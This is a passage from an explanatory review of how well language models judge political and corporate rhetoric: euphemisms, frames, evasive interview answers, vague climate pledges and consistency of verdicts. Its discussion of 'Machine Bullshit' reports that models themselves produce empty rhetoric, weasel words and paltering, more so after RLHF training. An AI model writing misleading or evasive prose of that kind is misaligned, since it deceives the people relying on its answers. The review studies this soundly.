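GPT-4o did much better in *Automatic detection of Russia-Ukraine war euphemisms* (Dilai, Davydov and colleagues, 2025). The dataset has 4,258 Ukrainian web passages containing terms such as "cotton" (an explosion), "birdie" (a drone) and "special military operation". Each passage had the term in brackets, and the model had to decide whether the writer was using it as a euphemism. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.81 with a plain prompt. Adding dictionary definitions of the wartime meanings, which GPT-4o had written itself, raised F1 to 0.92. Adding a list of the terms without definitions lowered it from 0.81 to 0.75.

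These scores overstate the model's skill, because two thirds of the passages contained a euphemism. A program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.80, almost the same as GPT-4o with the plain prompt. The share of correct answers, calculated from the published precision and recall, shows a clearer difference: 66% for the program, about 77% for GPT-4o with the plain prompt and about 88% with definitions. GPT-4o therefore has some skill at this, and a good deal of it came from the definitions.

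Results also varied by term. One Ukrainian verb usually means to put in work, but in wartime it also means to shell a position. Even with definitions, about seven in ten of GPT-4o's flags on that verb were wrong. Dilai and colleagues also report that the models often gave wrong synonyms or definitions for phrases they had labelled correctly. This is a serious fault in a critic of rhetoric, since a reader who asks about a euphemism mostly wants to know what it stands for.

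The two studies can be reconciled if judging a phrase someone has already picked out is easier than finding euphemisms in running text. Older work suggests the same. *EUREKA*, a 2022 entry in a euphemism-detection contest, concluded that software can classify euphemistic terms fairly well if an earlier step has identified the candidates. Identifying them is hard. *Searching for PETs* (Lee, Gavidia and colleagues, 2022) tested a system that didn't use a chat model on sentences that each contained a euphemism. The right phrase was among the system's top two candidates in 725 of 1,382 sentences, or 52%.

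*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares judging items with listing them, though it uses word lists and computer code instead of rhetoric. In one test, a model saw fifteen words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted the rule. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, F1 rose with model size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. For GPT-5.1, a newer model, the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01 when the model could reason before answering.

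That last result is encouraging for users of current models, but it may not apply to euphemism. Reasoning helped when the model could apply a short, exact rule to each word in turn. When the task was to write tests for computer programs from a prose description, reasoning narrowed the gap for one model but not for GPT-5.1. Defining euphemism as "a milder word for something" is more like giving the model a prose description than an exact rule, because applying the definition requires knowing what the plain word would have been.

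Searching a text for euphemisms also has the same base-rate problem as propaganda detection. When euphemisms are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. When given definitions, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 27% of the literal uses in the Ukrainian data, though these were deliberately chosen to be easy to mistake for euphemisms, unlike most phrases in a press release.

However, marking the phrase does not guarantee a good score. In *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether marked phrases in English and Turkish were euphemistic. For example, "disabled" is a euphemism in "a disabled vet" but literal in "the firewall is disabled". GPT-4o's F1 score averaged 0.75, slightly below the 0.77 of a small model trained for the task. The share of phrases GPT-4o called euphemistic was 10 to 18 percentage points higher than the annotators' share.

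The marking probably explains part of the difference between the Ukrainian result and the discourse-analysis pilot, but the studies differed in other ways too. The Ukrainian study supplied definitions, covered only 21 terms and their derivatives, and used four expert linguists who reached a kappa of 0.89. Testing one model on both tasks with the same political texts would settle the matter, but none of these studies did that. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do better at both tasks.

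Asking a model whether "released" is a euphemism in the agency's statement should get a more reliable answer than asking it to list all the euphemisms. But the answer may lean towards "yes", and readers can only ask about the word if they have already noticed it.

Even an expert can't always decide whether a word makes something sound milder or harsher. The Ukrainian annotators found that "cotton" sounded mild or even cheerful when used for an explosion on the enemy's side, but harsh for one in a Ukrainian city. Word choice can also affect a model's other judgements. In *PolBiX* (2025), judgemental wording changed whether models rated factual claims as true.

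### Turning frames into labels

A frame can run through a whole article without any single phrase expressing it. To count frames, researchers write a codebook of definitions, examples and rules for doubtful cases. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) wrote one for US news about the 2022 mpox epidemic in *Computational frame analysis revisited*. Two coders read 100 articles and noted recurring ways of presenting the epidemic. For each, they recorded the problem, its cause, the moral judgment and the proposed remedy. They ended up with seven frames, including "public health failure", which covers reports of inadequate measures that point to bureaucracy, scarce resources or incompetence. A coder then marks whether each frame is present in each article, counting only frames that appear explicitly.

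Kunjar and colleagues tested models on three parts of this work: picking out the articles that were really about mpox, writing a codebook, and detecting the seven frames. The table gives kappa for the first and third. The two human rows compare the coders with each other, and the other rows compare each model with one coder's final labels. The chat models worked from instructions alone, while DeBERTa and the word-count classifier were trained on a few hundred labelled articles.

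| Annotator | Is the article about mpox? | Which frames does it contain? |
|---|---|---|
| Human coders, first round | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Human coders, after discussion | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| DeBERTa | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.90 | 0.28 |

A program that only counts words beat every chat model on the simple question of topic. The chat models did better on average on frames, where meaning matters more, but DeBERTa beat Claude on the two most frequent frames, for which it had the most training examples. Claude's scores ranged from 0.95 on racial disparities and the disease's stigmatising name to 0.42 on epidemic preparedness, which the human coders had also found difficult in their first round. The scores for single frames are rough because there were only 100 test articles, and the rarer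 frames appeared in about ten of them.

Kunjar and colleagues take the coders' improvement from 0.57 to 0.84 as evidence that discussion gives people an understanding that models lack. They tried to imitate discussion by giving a model human feedback and by fine-tuning, but neither produced a comparable gain. The comparison somewhat favours the coders, though, because they seem to have relabelled the same 100 articles after talking through their differences, so part of the rise may reflect disputes they had already settled. Claude agreed with the final labels slightly better than the coders had agreed with each other before talking. That puts it near the level of a careful coder working alone, which is roughly where Nakamura and colleagues placed recent models on other political texts.

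When a chat model wrote the codebook itself, its eleven frames matched five of the coders' seven fairly well, but frames with similar names could differ in content. The model's "global health cooperation" covered obstacles to healthcare access worldwide, while the coders' "global relations" also included the argument for putting national interests first. When a model then labelled articles with each codebook, the labels differed. Someone who asks a chatbot how a statement frames job cuts is in effect asking it to write a codebook and apply it in one step, and an equally careful reader might define the frames differently.

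### Where labels hold up and where they don't

Agreement between annotators can be low even when they are trained and use a well-known theory. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) studied evaluative language in TED talks, using a scheme with three categories: affect expresses feelings, judgement assesses people's conduct or character, and appreciation assesses things. Pairs of linguistics students labelled the talks, a senior researcher labelled a sample of 440 sentences, and three mid-sized open models did the same task.

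| Agreement (alpha) | Any evaluation | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Each model with the senior researcher | 0.30–0.35 | 0.37–0.47 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.30–0.33 |

Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the human nor the model labels are reliable enough to train a classifier on. The students weren't native English speakers and did not discuss their disagreements pair by pair, so a practised team would probably do better. But some sentences would divide any team, such as "I think it's been a weird 100 years". One student labelled it appreciation because the years are the target, and another labelled it judgement, presumably because they read it as a comment on how people had behaved.

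The low scores on judgement matter most for political criticism, which is largely about conduct. When scored separately against the senior researcher's labels, the models found only 16 to 22% of the sentences that expressed judgement, and they often labelled such sentences as affect. The models missed evaluations here, whereas GPT-4o tended to find too many in the euphemism tests. Imamovic and colleagues had told their models to be cautious, which probably explains some of the difference.

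A narrower rule can produce much better agreement. In *Conflict or Strategy?*, Sobhy (2026) had three open models label 28,592 French headlines about the radical-left La France insoumise (LFI) and the radical-right Rassemblement National (RN), and took the majority vote. The codebook allowed a conflict frame only if the headline contained an explicit verb of confrontation aimed at a named opponent. Under this rule, "LFI attacks the government over pensions" qualifies but "LFI outraged by X's remarks" doesn't.

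Two researchers then labelled 400 of the headlines without seeing the models' answers. Sobhy had deliberately included many headlines on which the models disagreed, to test the method where it was weakest. The researchers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 for conflict and 0.81 for strategy, a frame that treats politics as an electoral game. It was lower on whether a headline makes a party look legitimate (0.64) and whether it assigns blame (0.52).

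The audit also compared the models' majority vote with the researchers' final labels. The two matched on 90% of headlines for conflict, 93% for strategy and 75% for legitimacy. For legitimacy, the match rate was 93% when all three models gave the same answer, 60% when two did, and 31% when all three differed, though only 16 headlines fell into that last group. Disagreement between models was therefore a useful warning that a label might be wrong.

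A label can follow the codebook without showing that a headline is spin. Sobhy's rules count "Marine Le Pen sentenced to five years of ineligibility" as delegitimising because it associates a party leader with a judicial sanction, but the headline also plainly reports what a court decided. Anyone who used these labels to accuse newspapers of bias would be treating some accurate news as an attack.

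### When the evidence lies outside the text

The same limit applies to the main result of Sobhy's study. LFI appeared in a conflict frame in 13.8% of its headlines and RN in 8.7%, a gap that all three models reproduced. The press may have chosen to portray LFI as combative, or the gap may reflect how the parties behaved, since LFI led the opposition to the pension reform in parliament and on the streets while RN was trying to look respectable. As Sobhy points out, the headlines alone can't show which explanation is right. Better labelling wouldn't help, because choosing between them requires a record of what the parties did.

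Omissions are even harder to notice, because they leave no words to label. *AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) tested whether models could spot deletions from poems, number sequences and records of changes to computer code. According to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models that saw the original and edited versions side by side found insertions with an F1 between 0.86 and 0.995, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. The suggested cause is that the attention mechanism, which relates the parts of a text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Marking the deletions with placeholders improved the results.

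Newer models may well have improved on this test, but Fu and colleagues caution that solving it would not show that a model can handle subtler omissions, such as missing evidence. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness when they planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review them. After adjusting for false alarms on keys with no errors, detection was 0.30 for entries that didn't belong and 0.09 for entries that were missing. To notice a missing entry, a reviewer has to work out what the key should have contained, rather than just examine what is there.

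The reader of the agency's statement has no full version to compare it with. When a fuller record does exist, the study of clinical notes suggests checking its facts one by one. In one of the study's examples, a model that judged a whole note passed it, while a procedure that checked each fact separately named the one that was missing. A user with last year's staffing plan could likewise check whether the statement mentions each item in the plan.

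Agentless phrasing is easier to spot than omission because the gap is visible in the sentence, and even ordinary software can find it. Naming the missing agent is harder, and the studies above test only simpler versions of that task. GPT-4o identified the main agent in 83% of the articles about 7 October, but it chose from a short list of parties to the conflict, plus "other" and "none in particular". Sobhy's "aggressor" label goes to a party that is the grammatical subject of a confrontation verb, so the headline names that party. Even so, the models' vote found only about half of the cases that the researchers had marked.

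A model could suggest that the executive board decided on the agency's job cuts. That would be a reasonable guess from how agencies usually work, but a minister might have ordered them, and only a record such as board minutes or a budget letter could show who made the decision. An interview gives a critic slightly more evidence, because the critic can compare an evasive answer with the reporter's question.

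## Can models tell when an official or a company is avoiding the point?

Psychologists use the word equivocation for speech that is ambiguous, contradictory, off the point or evasive. In interviews they usually measure it by the reply rate, the share of questions that get a direct answer. Peter Bull of the University of York summarised the British findings in *Slippery politicians?* (2003), an article in The Psychologist. In 33 television interviews, four party leaders, including Margaret Thatcher and John Major, directly answered 46% of questions. A separate study of other interviews with Thatcher and Neil Kinnock found a rate of 39%.

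People who build evasion detectors often cite figures that put the rate of clear answers at only 39 to 46% for politicians, compared with 70 to 89% for non-politicians. The non-politician range comes from just three interviews, with Diana, Princess of Wales (78%), Monica Lewinsky (89%) and Louise Woodward, an au pair convicted of manslaughter (70%). More evidence supports the figures for politicians. Waddle and Bull later analysed 26 interviews with more recent British party leaders and found that reply rates had changed little. Rates in parliament can be much lower. Bull and Strawson, in *Can't answer?*, found that Theresa May replied to only 11% of Jeremy Corbyn's questions at Prime Minister's Questions in 2016–17. She mostly evaded covertly, by ignoring the question, modifying it, or implying that she had already answered it.

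How often people avoid the point depends a lot on what the interviewer asks, so a critic who counts non-answers is partly measuring the interviewer's questions. The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues argue that people equivocate when they have to reply but every possible reply would have bad consequences, as when a friend asks whether they liked an unsuitable present. In 2001 the interviewer David Dimbleby asked Tony Blair, then prime minister, whether he was ashamed of British railways. "Yes" would have condemned Blair's own government and "no" would have been hard to believe, so he said he was not proud of them. During that election campaign, according to the article in The Psychologist, party leaders replied to 73% of questions from the public but only 47% from professional interviewers. Of the professionals' questions, 58% had no safe answer, compared with 19% of the public's.

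### Sorting answers by clarity and type

The main test of whether models can recognise evasion is CLARITY, a contest that Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) describe in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*. The data come from 287 interviews with US presidents between 2006 and 2023. Many questions had several parts, so the organisers used ChatGPT to split them, and human annotators labelled the answer to each part. Contestants had 3,448 labelled question-answer pairs for training and 308 for development, and the final ranking used another 237 with hidden labels.

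Each answer gets one of nine types, and each type belongs to exactly one of three levels of clarity.

| Clarity | Type | What the speaker does | Share of training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the information in the form requested | 31% |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Conveys the information without stating it | 14% |
| Ambivalent | General | Answers without the detail requested | 11% |
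| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives half an answer | 2% |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | 20% |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Takes up the topic, then shifts to another point | 11% |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Openly refuses to answer | 4% |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Admits not knowing | 3% |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | 3% |

*PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) applied the same scheme to Romanian presidents. In one example, a journalist asked whether forests were a matter of national security. The president replied that they were "a matter of national spirit" and that he was confident things would improve.

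The label for this answer is deflection, one of the five ambivalent types. The question calls for a yes or a no, and the president gives neither, so this isn't a clear reply. It isn't a clear non-reply either, because he doesn't refuse to answer, plead ignorance or ask what the journalist means. He talks about forests, so he hasn't ignored the question altogether, but he replaces security with spirit and moves on to his optimism.

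A reader could fairly object that "a matter of spirit" implies "not of security", which would make the answer implicit. A model that labeled it "implicit" would get the type wrong but the clarity right, because both types count as ambivalent. A model that labeled it "explicit" would get both the type and the clarity wrong.

The example also shows why calling an answer "ambivalent" doesn't accuse the speaker of evasion. An implicit answer may tell the listener everything they wanted to know, and a general one may be all the speaker can offer. Only dodging and deflection, which together make up 32% of the training pairs, plainly avoid the point. If a reporter had asked the agency whether there would be compulsory redundancies, the sentence in its statement on job cuts that raises them and then promises support would probably count as deflection.

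### How well models do

The contest ranked systems by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label and so counts rare labels as much as common ones. The best system, from the team TeleAI, scored 0.89 on clarity and 0.68 on type. Most did much worse. The middle entry on the organisers' leaderboard scored 0.75 on clarity and 0.45 on type.

TeleAI and other leading teams prompted chat models in stages, while many entrants trained smaller classifiers on the labelled pairs. Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim took a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen3 model (*CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026). Tran Tan and Dinh Thien prompted Grok-4-Fast to reason step by step (*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026). Stefan and Nisioi trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 (*SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026). Sage and Greco tried both approaches (*KCLarity at SemEval-2026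 Task 6*, 2026).

| System | Method | Clarity | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleAI | Prompted, in stages | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Turk and colleagues | Prompted, three models voting | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Tran Tan and Dinh Thien | Prompted, with reasoning | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Stefan and Nisioi | Trained RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Sage and Greco | Prompted GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Sage and Greco | Trained RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.45 |

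A well-built trained classifier matched a vote of three far larger chat models on clarity, but prompted systems were usually ahead on type. Small differences between individual results mean little. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien calculated a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.57 for their best type score on the 308 development pairs. Sage and Greco's RoBERTa slightly outscored GPT-5.2 on those pairs but scored lower than it on the hidden ones. The advantage of chat models on type is convincing mainly because it recurs across many teams. Thomas and colleagues report that even elaborate systems built only from small trained classifiers stalled at about 0.50.

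It is less certain how the winner, TeleAI, compares with the organisers' baseline, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In the organisers' overview of March 2026, the baseline scored 0.68 on both tasks, tying with TeleAI on type. But Tran Tan and Dinh Thien report that the organisers later revised those scores to 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for type. On the revised scores, TeleAI leads by 0.11 on type, and its lead on clarity shrinks from 0.21 to 0.07.

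Precision is more useful than rank to someone reading a single verdict. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that the first stage of the two-stage system that placed third on clarity was right about 85% of the hidden-test answers it called ambivalent, and found 75% of all the ambivalent answers. Models do much worse on propaganda techniques, though most of those techniques are also far rarer in news articles than ambivalent answers are in these interviews.

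### Why naming the type is harder

Part of the gap between the two scores follows from the mapping. Mistaking a dodge for a deflection doesn't lower the clarity score, because both count as ambivalent. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien report that, on the development pairs, Grok-4-Fast averaged an F1 of 0.85 on the three types of clear non-reply and scored 0.73 on explicit answers, but averaged only 0.27 on the five ambivalent types. Refusals and pleas of ignorance tend to use stock phrases, but to tell the ambivalent types apart, a model has to work out how the answer relates to the question.

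When Grok labelled an answer as dodging, it was usually right (precision 0.83), but it applied the label to only 19% of the actual dodges. It labelled about another 16% as deflection, which would still have told a reader that the speaker had moved away from the question, so roughly a third were flagged in one way or the other. It labelled about a fifth of the dodges as implicit answers, reading into them a meaning that the annotators hadn't found. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suggest that step-by-step reasoning can extract too specific an intention from vague political language. Grok also mislabelled 42% of the real implicit answers as explicit.

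Annotators also find the labels hard to agree on, with a kappa of 0.64 on clarity but only 0.48 on type. Models struggle on the same answers as people. Stefan and Nisioi's RoBERTa classifier matched the majority label for type on 58% of the development pairs where all three annotators agreed, and on 32% where they split two to one. Stefan and Nisioi also explain that the contest counts a prediction as correct if it matches any annotator's label. The official scores for type are therefore generous, since that rule raises their classifier's accuracy on type from 44% to 59% on the development pairs.

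A newer model, GPT-5.4, did better on type but not on clarity. In the Romanian study by Ștefan and Nisioi, it scored 0.63 on type for the English development pairs, compared with 0.51 for Grok-4-Fast. It scored 0.70 on clarity when it judged clarity directly and 0.76 when the researchers derived clarity from the type, a method that gave Grok 0.80. More capable models have since appeared, so scores on type are probably higher today. On 296 Romanian pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 0.76 on clarity and 0.67 on type, but those pairs may be easier. Ștefan and Nisioi discarded every question with several parts, and their annotators, who met three times with an expert to settle hard cases, agreed more (0.84 on clarity and 0.68 on type). Their agreement on deflection was still only 0.36.

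The discarded questions also make the two countries hard to compare. Clear replies make up 55% of the Romanian data and 31% of the American. Romanian presidents may be more forthcoming, but the gap could also arise because only the American data include cases where a speaker faces several questions at once and can easily leave one unanswered.

### What a transcript can't settle

These labels describe how an answer relates to a question, not the speaker's honesty or motives. Thomas and colleagues warn against using a model's output as stand-alone evidence about a politician. An official who claims ignorance gets that label whether or not the claim is true. To check the claim, a critic would need evidence such as an email showing that the official already had the information. When a prime minister implies that she has already answered, the critic needs the earlier answer.

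A missing fact can change whether a reply is labeled evasive. Suppose a reporter in 2010 asked a politician whether the US Federal Reserve had made the right move, and the politician replied that Ben Bernanke was doing a great job. The reply implies "yes", but it sounds like a change of subject to a reader who doesn't know that Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. Large models can probably identify Bernanke, but probably not the head of procurement at a small agency.

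Context from the interview helps too. In tests by Turk and colleagues, showing chat models everything the interviewer had just asked, not only the part being judged, raised the average clarity score from 0.49 to 0.54. A press release has no interviewer, so the user has to supply the question, for example "does the statement say whether there will be compulsory redundancies?" Answering that question is close to the clarity task, which models do fairly well, but CLARITY contains spoken answers from presidents and no written statements from press offices.

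### Companies and their promises

Corporate climate reports have the same problem, because a company chooses which questions to address. The usual complaint is greenwashing, or making a business look better for the environment than it is. A model can't measure that from a report alone, so researchers have focused on one part it can judge, whether a promise is specific. "We are committed to a low-carbon future" commits a company to almost nothing, while readers can check a
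promise like "We will cut emissions from our own sites by 40% between 2019 and 2030."

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used this distinction in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*. They trained ClimateBERT, a small language model adapted to climate texts, on paragraphs that people had labelled. The model finds the paragraphs of an annual report that contain climate commitments and classifies each as specific or vague. The cheap talk index is the share of commitments that are vague. If a report makes 20 commitments and 14 are vague, the index is 0.70.

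The labelled paragraphs show only whether the classifier recognises vagueness as people do. Bingler and colleagues also compared the index with evidence from outside the reports, and found that more cheap talk was associated with faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. This makes the index more credible as a warning sign across many companies, but it can't show whether a particular report is greenwash, because a company may keep a vague promise or break a precise one. To judge that, a critic would need the company's emissions data, spending plans and record on earlier targets.

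A judge of such reports should also give a disclosure the same score after an editor makes it more fluent and confident but leaves every target, date and figure unchanged, because the commitments are the same. A higher score would mean that the judge rewards style. A judge that looks for specificity may resist such polish but still give credit for irrelevant detail. For example, it might reward the number in "Colleagues at all 14 of our sites are advancing our climate journey", although the statement doesn't commit the company to anything.

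### Empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) offer a broader set of four categories in *Machine Bullshit*. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for whether it is true. They developed the categories to describe what language models write, but the categories fit official and corporate prose just as well.

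| Category | Meaning | Invented example from an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent wording that adds nothing of substance | "We are shaping a future-ready organisation" |
| Weasel words | Qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | "The changes may help to improve some services" |
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | "We hired 60 people this year" (while cutting 400 posts) |
| Unverified claims | Assertions with no evidence behind them | "Staff overwhelmingly support the plan" |

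A model can spot the first two largely from the wording. The wording also partly reveals an unverified claim, since the statement cites no survey, though one may exist. Paltering is harder to spot this way because every sentence in it may be true. For example, a seller who is asked whether a car has ever had mechanical problems might say that it ran well in freezing weather yesterday. The CLARITY scheme would probably classify this as an implicit "no". A critic needs the repair history to tell whether the answer misleads, and without it can say only that the seller didn't answer directly.

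Liang and colleagues found all four habits in the models themselves. They tested models on 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of AI assistant, and on marketplace and political questions. The habits became more common after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly. Prompting a model to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. On political topics, weasel words were the most common habit. Another model assigned these labels, so the counts include its errors.

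A model that uses weasel words may still be a good critic, since recognising them and avoiding them are separate skills. But its critique may have the same faults as the statement it criticises. For example, "This wording could suggest an attempt to deflect" is itself a weasel phrase, and it doesn't help the reader check the charge.

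## Does the same text get the same verdict twice?

Someone who doubts a model's reading of a press release can submit the release again and see whether the answer changes. They can also reword the question, ask in another language or try another model. Each of these checks can change the answer for a different reason.

| What changes | Why the verdict may change |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeated run) | The model chooses its words partly at random |
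| The wording of the prompt | The model reacts to phrasing as well as meaning |
| The language of the prompt | The model learned each language from different texts |
| The model | Developers use different training data and methods |

Because none of these checks compares a verdict with a known correct answer, they are easy to run, but a verdict can pass all of them and still be wrong.

### Asking again

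A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a user asks whether an agency's statement on job cuts is spin, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. Two runs will agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so it will answer "yes" every time, even though the underlying probabilities are still 60% and 40%.

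*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), which had models label distorted patterns of thinking, deliberately kept some randomness because identical answers at temperature 0 would have been trivial. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that lower temperatures made models' evaluations of trust more consistent, but found no clear link between temperature and accuracy.

Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three models code German survey responses twice at that setting, with a fixed seed, which is meant to make the random draws repeatable. Only Mistral NeMo gave exactly the same codes both times, though GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 came very close. Small changes in settings or computing environment can also alter the output, sometimes substantially, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible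 Text Annotation* (2026). People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't control its settings or computing environment.

*Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between models and across runs. Thirty-three people, mostly academics, and eight model variants rated 100 short texts on a five-point scale, with 25 texts for each of four dimensions. The models repeated the task on three consecutive days in August 2024.

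| Dimension | Agreement among people (alpha) | Agreement among models (alpha) | Each model across three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.97 to 1.00, except Gemini at −0.41 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.84 |

The last column gives the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between texts with the differences between runs. It is 1 when every run gives the same ratings.

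The models agreed with each other more than people did on political leaning and emotional intensity. But five of the eight model variants were from OpenAI, and two of those were GPT-4o with different prompts. The study also counts each model's three runs as separate raters when it compares average ratings. If it does the same when calculating the alphas, they partly measure how well a model agrees with itself.

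The low correlations for sarcasm are also hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 gave nearly every sentence in that set a 4, and when scores barely differ between texts, even tiny differences between runs lower the correlation. Gemini's −0.41 on political leaning is stranger, since the same model scored 0.99 on sentiment over the same three days. The negative correlation might come from a mistake in recording the answers.

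Bojić and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can effectively replicate human analysis of political leaning. Their main evidence is that the models' average ratings didn't differ significantly from people's. This is a weak test, because the averages would also match if people rated two sentences 1 and 5 and a model rated them 5 and 1. The study's sentences were also much plainer than a press release. One of them said that lower taxes are the best way to stimulate growth.

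High agreement between runs mostly shows that a model repeats its mistakes. In the discourse-analysis pilot, GPT-4o and Llama-4 Maverick both listed "carnage" as a euphemism, and a model that confuses charged words with mild ones may well do so again on another run.

### Rewording the question

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for each of two tasks and ran them at temperature 0 so that only the wording varied. The first task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the meaning of the question, and worst when asked what answer the questioner would expect.

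In the second task, the models graded the truth of 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale. Changing the prompt hardly affected how close their grades were to the right ones on average, though they gave the exact grade only about 30% of the time. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency", meaning that the model reaches the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

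The figures support a weaker claim, that the average grade stayed stable across prompts while individual grades changed a good deal. Depending on the pair, two prompts gave the same grade to only 46 to 71% of the statements. This matters to anyone who wants a verdict on one press release, because they see a single grade, not the average.

Both of Liu's models are small and dated. Nakamura and colleagues also varied their prompts, but they tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Small changes to the prompt affected most models' verdicts significantly more on texts that had divided the human coders. Techniques such as telling the model to act as an expert had little effect compared with stating explicit rules for the labels.

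Models' answers may be even less consistent when the question invites an opinion. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used five multiple-choice prompts to ask Gemma 3 12B for its own stance on politicians' social media posts. In 27% of 2,000 cases, fewer than four of the five prompts produced the same stance. Among the models tested, all small enough to run locally, larger ones were no more consistent than smaller ones, except in the DeepSeek family.

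### How a choice of model can decide the result

Unstable labels are a bigger problem when someone adds them up. Suppose a journalist wants to show that one ministry spins more than another, and has a model label hundreds of statements from each. Different reasonable choices of model, prompt and settings will produce somewhat different labels, which may change which ministry appears to spin more.

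In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. LLM hacking can happen by accident, and the choices alter the data before any analysis begins.

They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including ideology, stance, framing and misinformation. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they checked whether each model's labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels,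 using the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05.

The results for the best model, one of the smallest, and labels assigned at random were:

| Error | What it would mean for the ministries | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False difference | They spin equally, but the labels show a gap | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed difference | One spins more, but the labels show no gap | 32% | 59% | 93% |
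| Reversed difference | The labels blame the wrong ministry | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The first row covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those where they did. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rows, which weights both kinds of hypothesis equally. By this measure, the smallest models were barely better than random labels. Risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology, factuality and framing, and judging spin is more like judging framing than detecting humour.

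A researcher who wanted a wrong result could usually get one by choosing the right model and prompt. Where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94% of cases. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could invent or hide a difference in roughly 70% of cases. Some combination also gave the right answer in nearly every case, so a reader who sees only the published result can't tell whether the researcher picked a combination that gave the right answer.

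Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. This is partly because a few changed labels can move p from 0.04 to 0.06, which the study counts as an error. But errors remained common well away from the threshold. In one task, even highly accurate labels, with an F1 of 0.93, led to wrong conclusions half the time.

Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well people agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Nakamura and colleagues that models and people struggle with the same texts. Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and they measured the risk of wrong conclusions rather than errors on individual texts. A few errors concentrated in one group can distort a comparison between two groups more than many errors spread evenly across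 both.

Suppose that both ministries use spin in 30% of their statements, and that the model catches 80% of it in each case. It also wrongly flags 20% of the defence ministry's clean statements, because talk of threats and enemies sounds loaded, but only 10% of the culture ministry's. The shares of flagged statements are then:

Defence: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38

Culture: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31

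Adding more statements makes the false result look more reliable. A gap of seven points wouldn't be significant with 200 statements from each ministry, but with 1,000 from each, p would be about 0.001.

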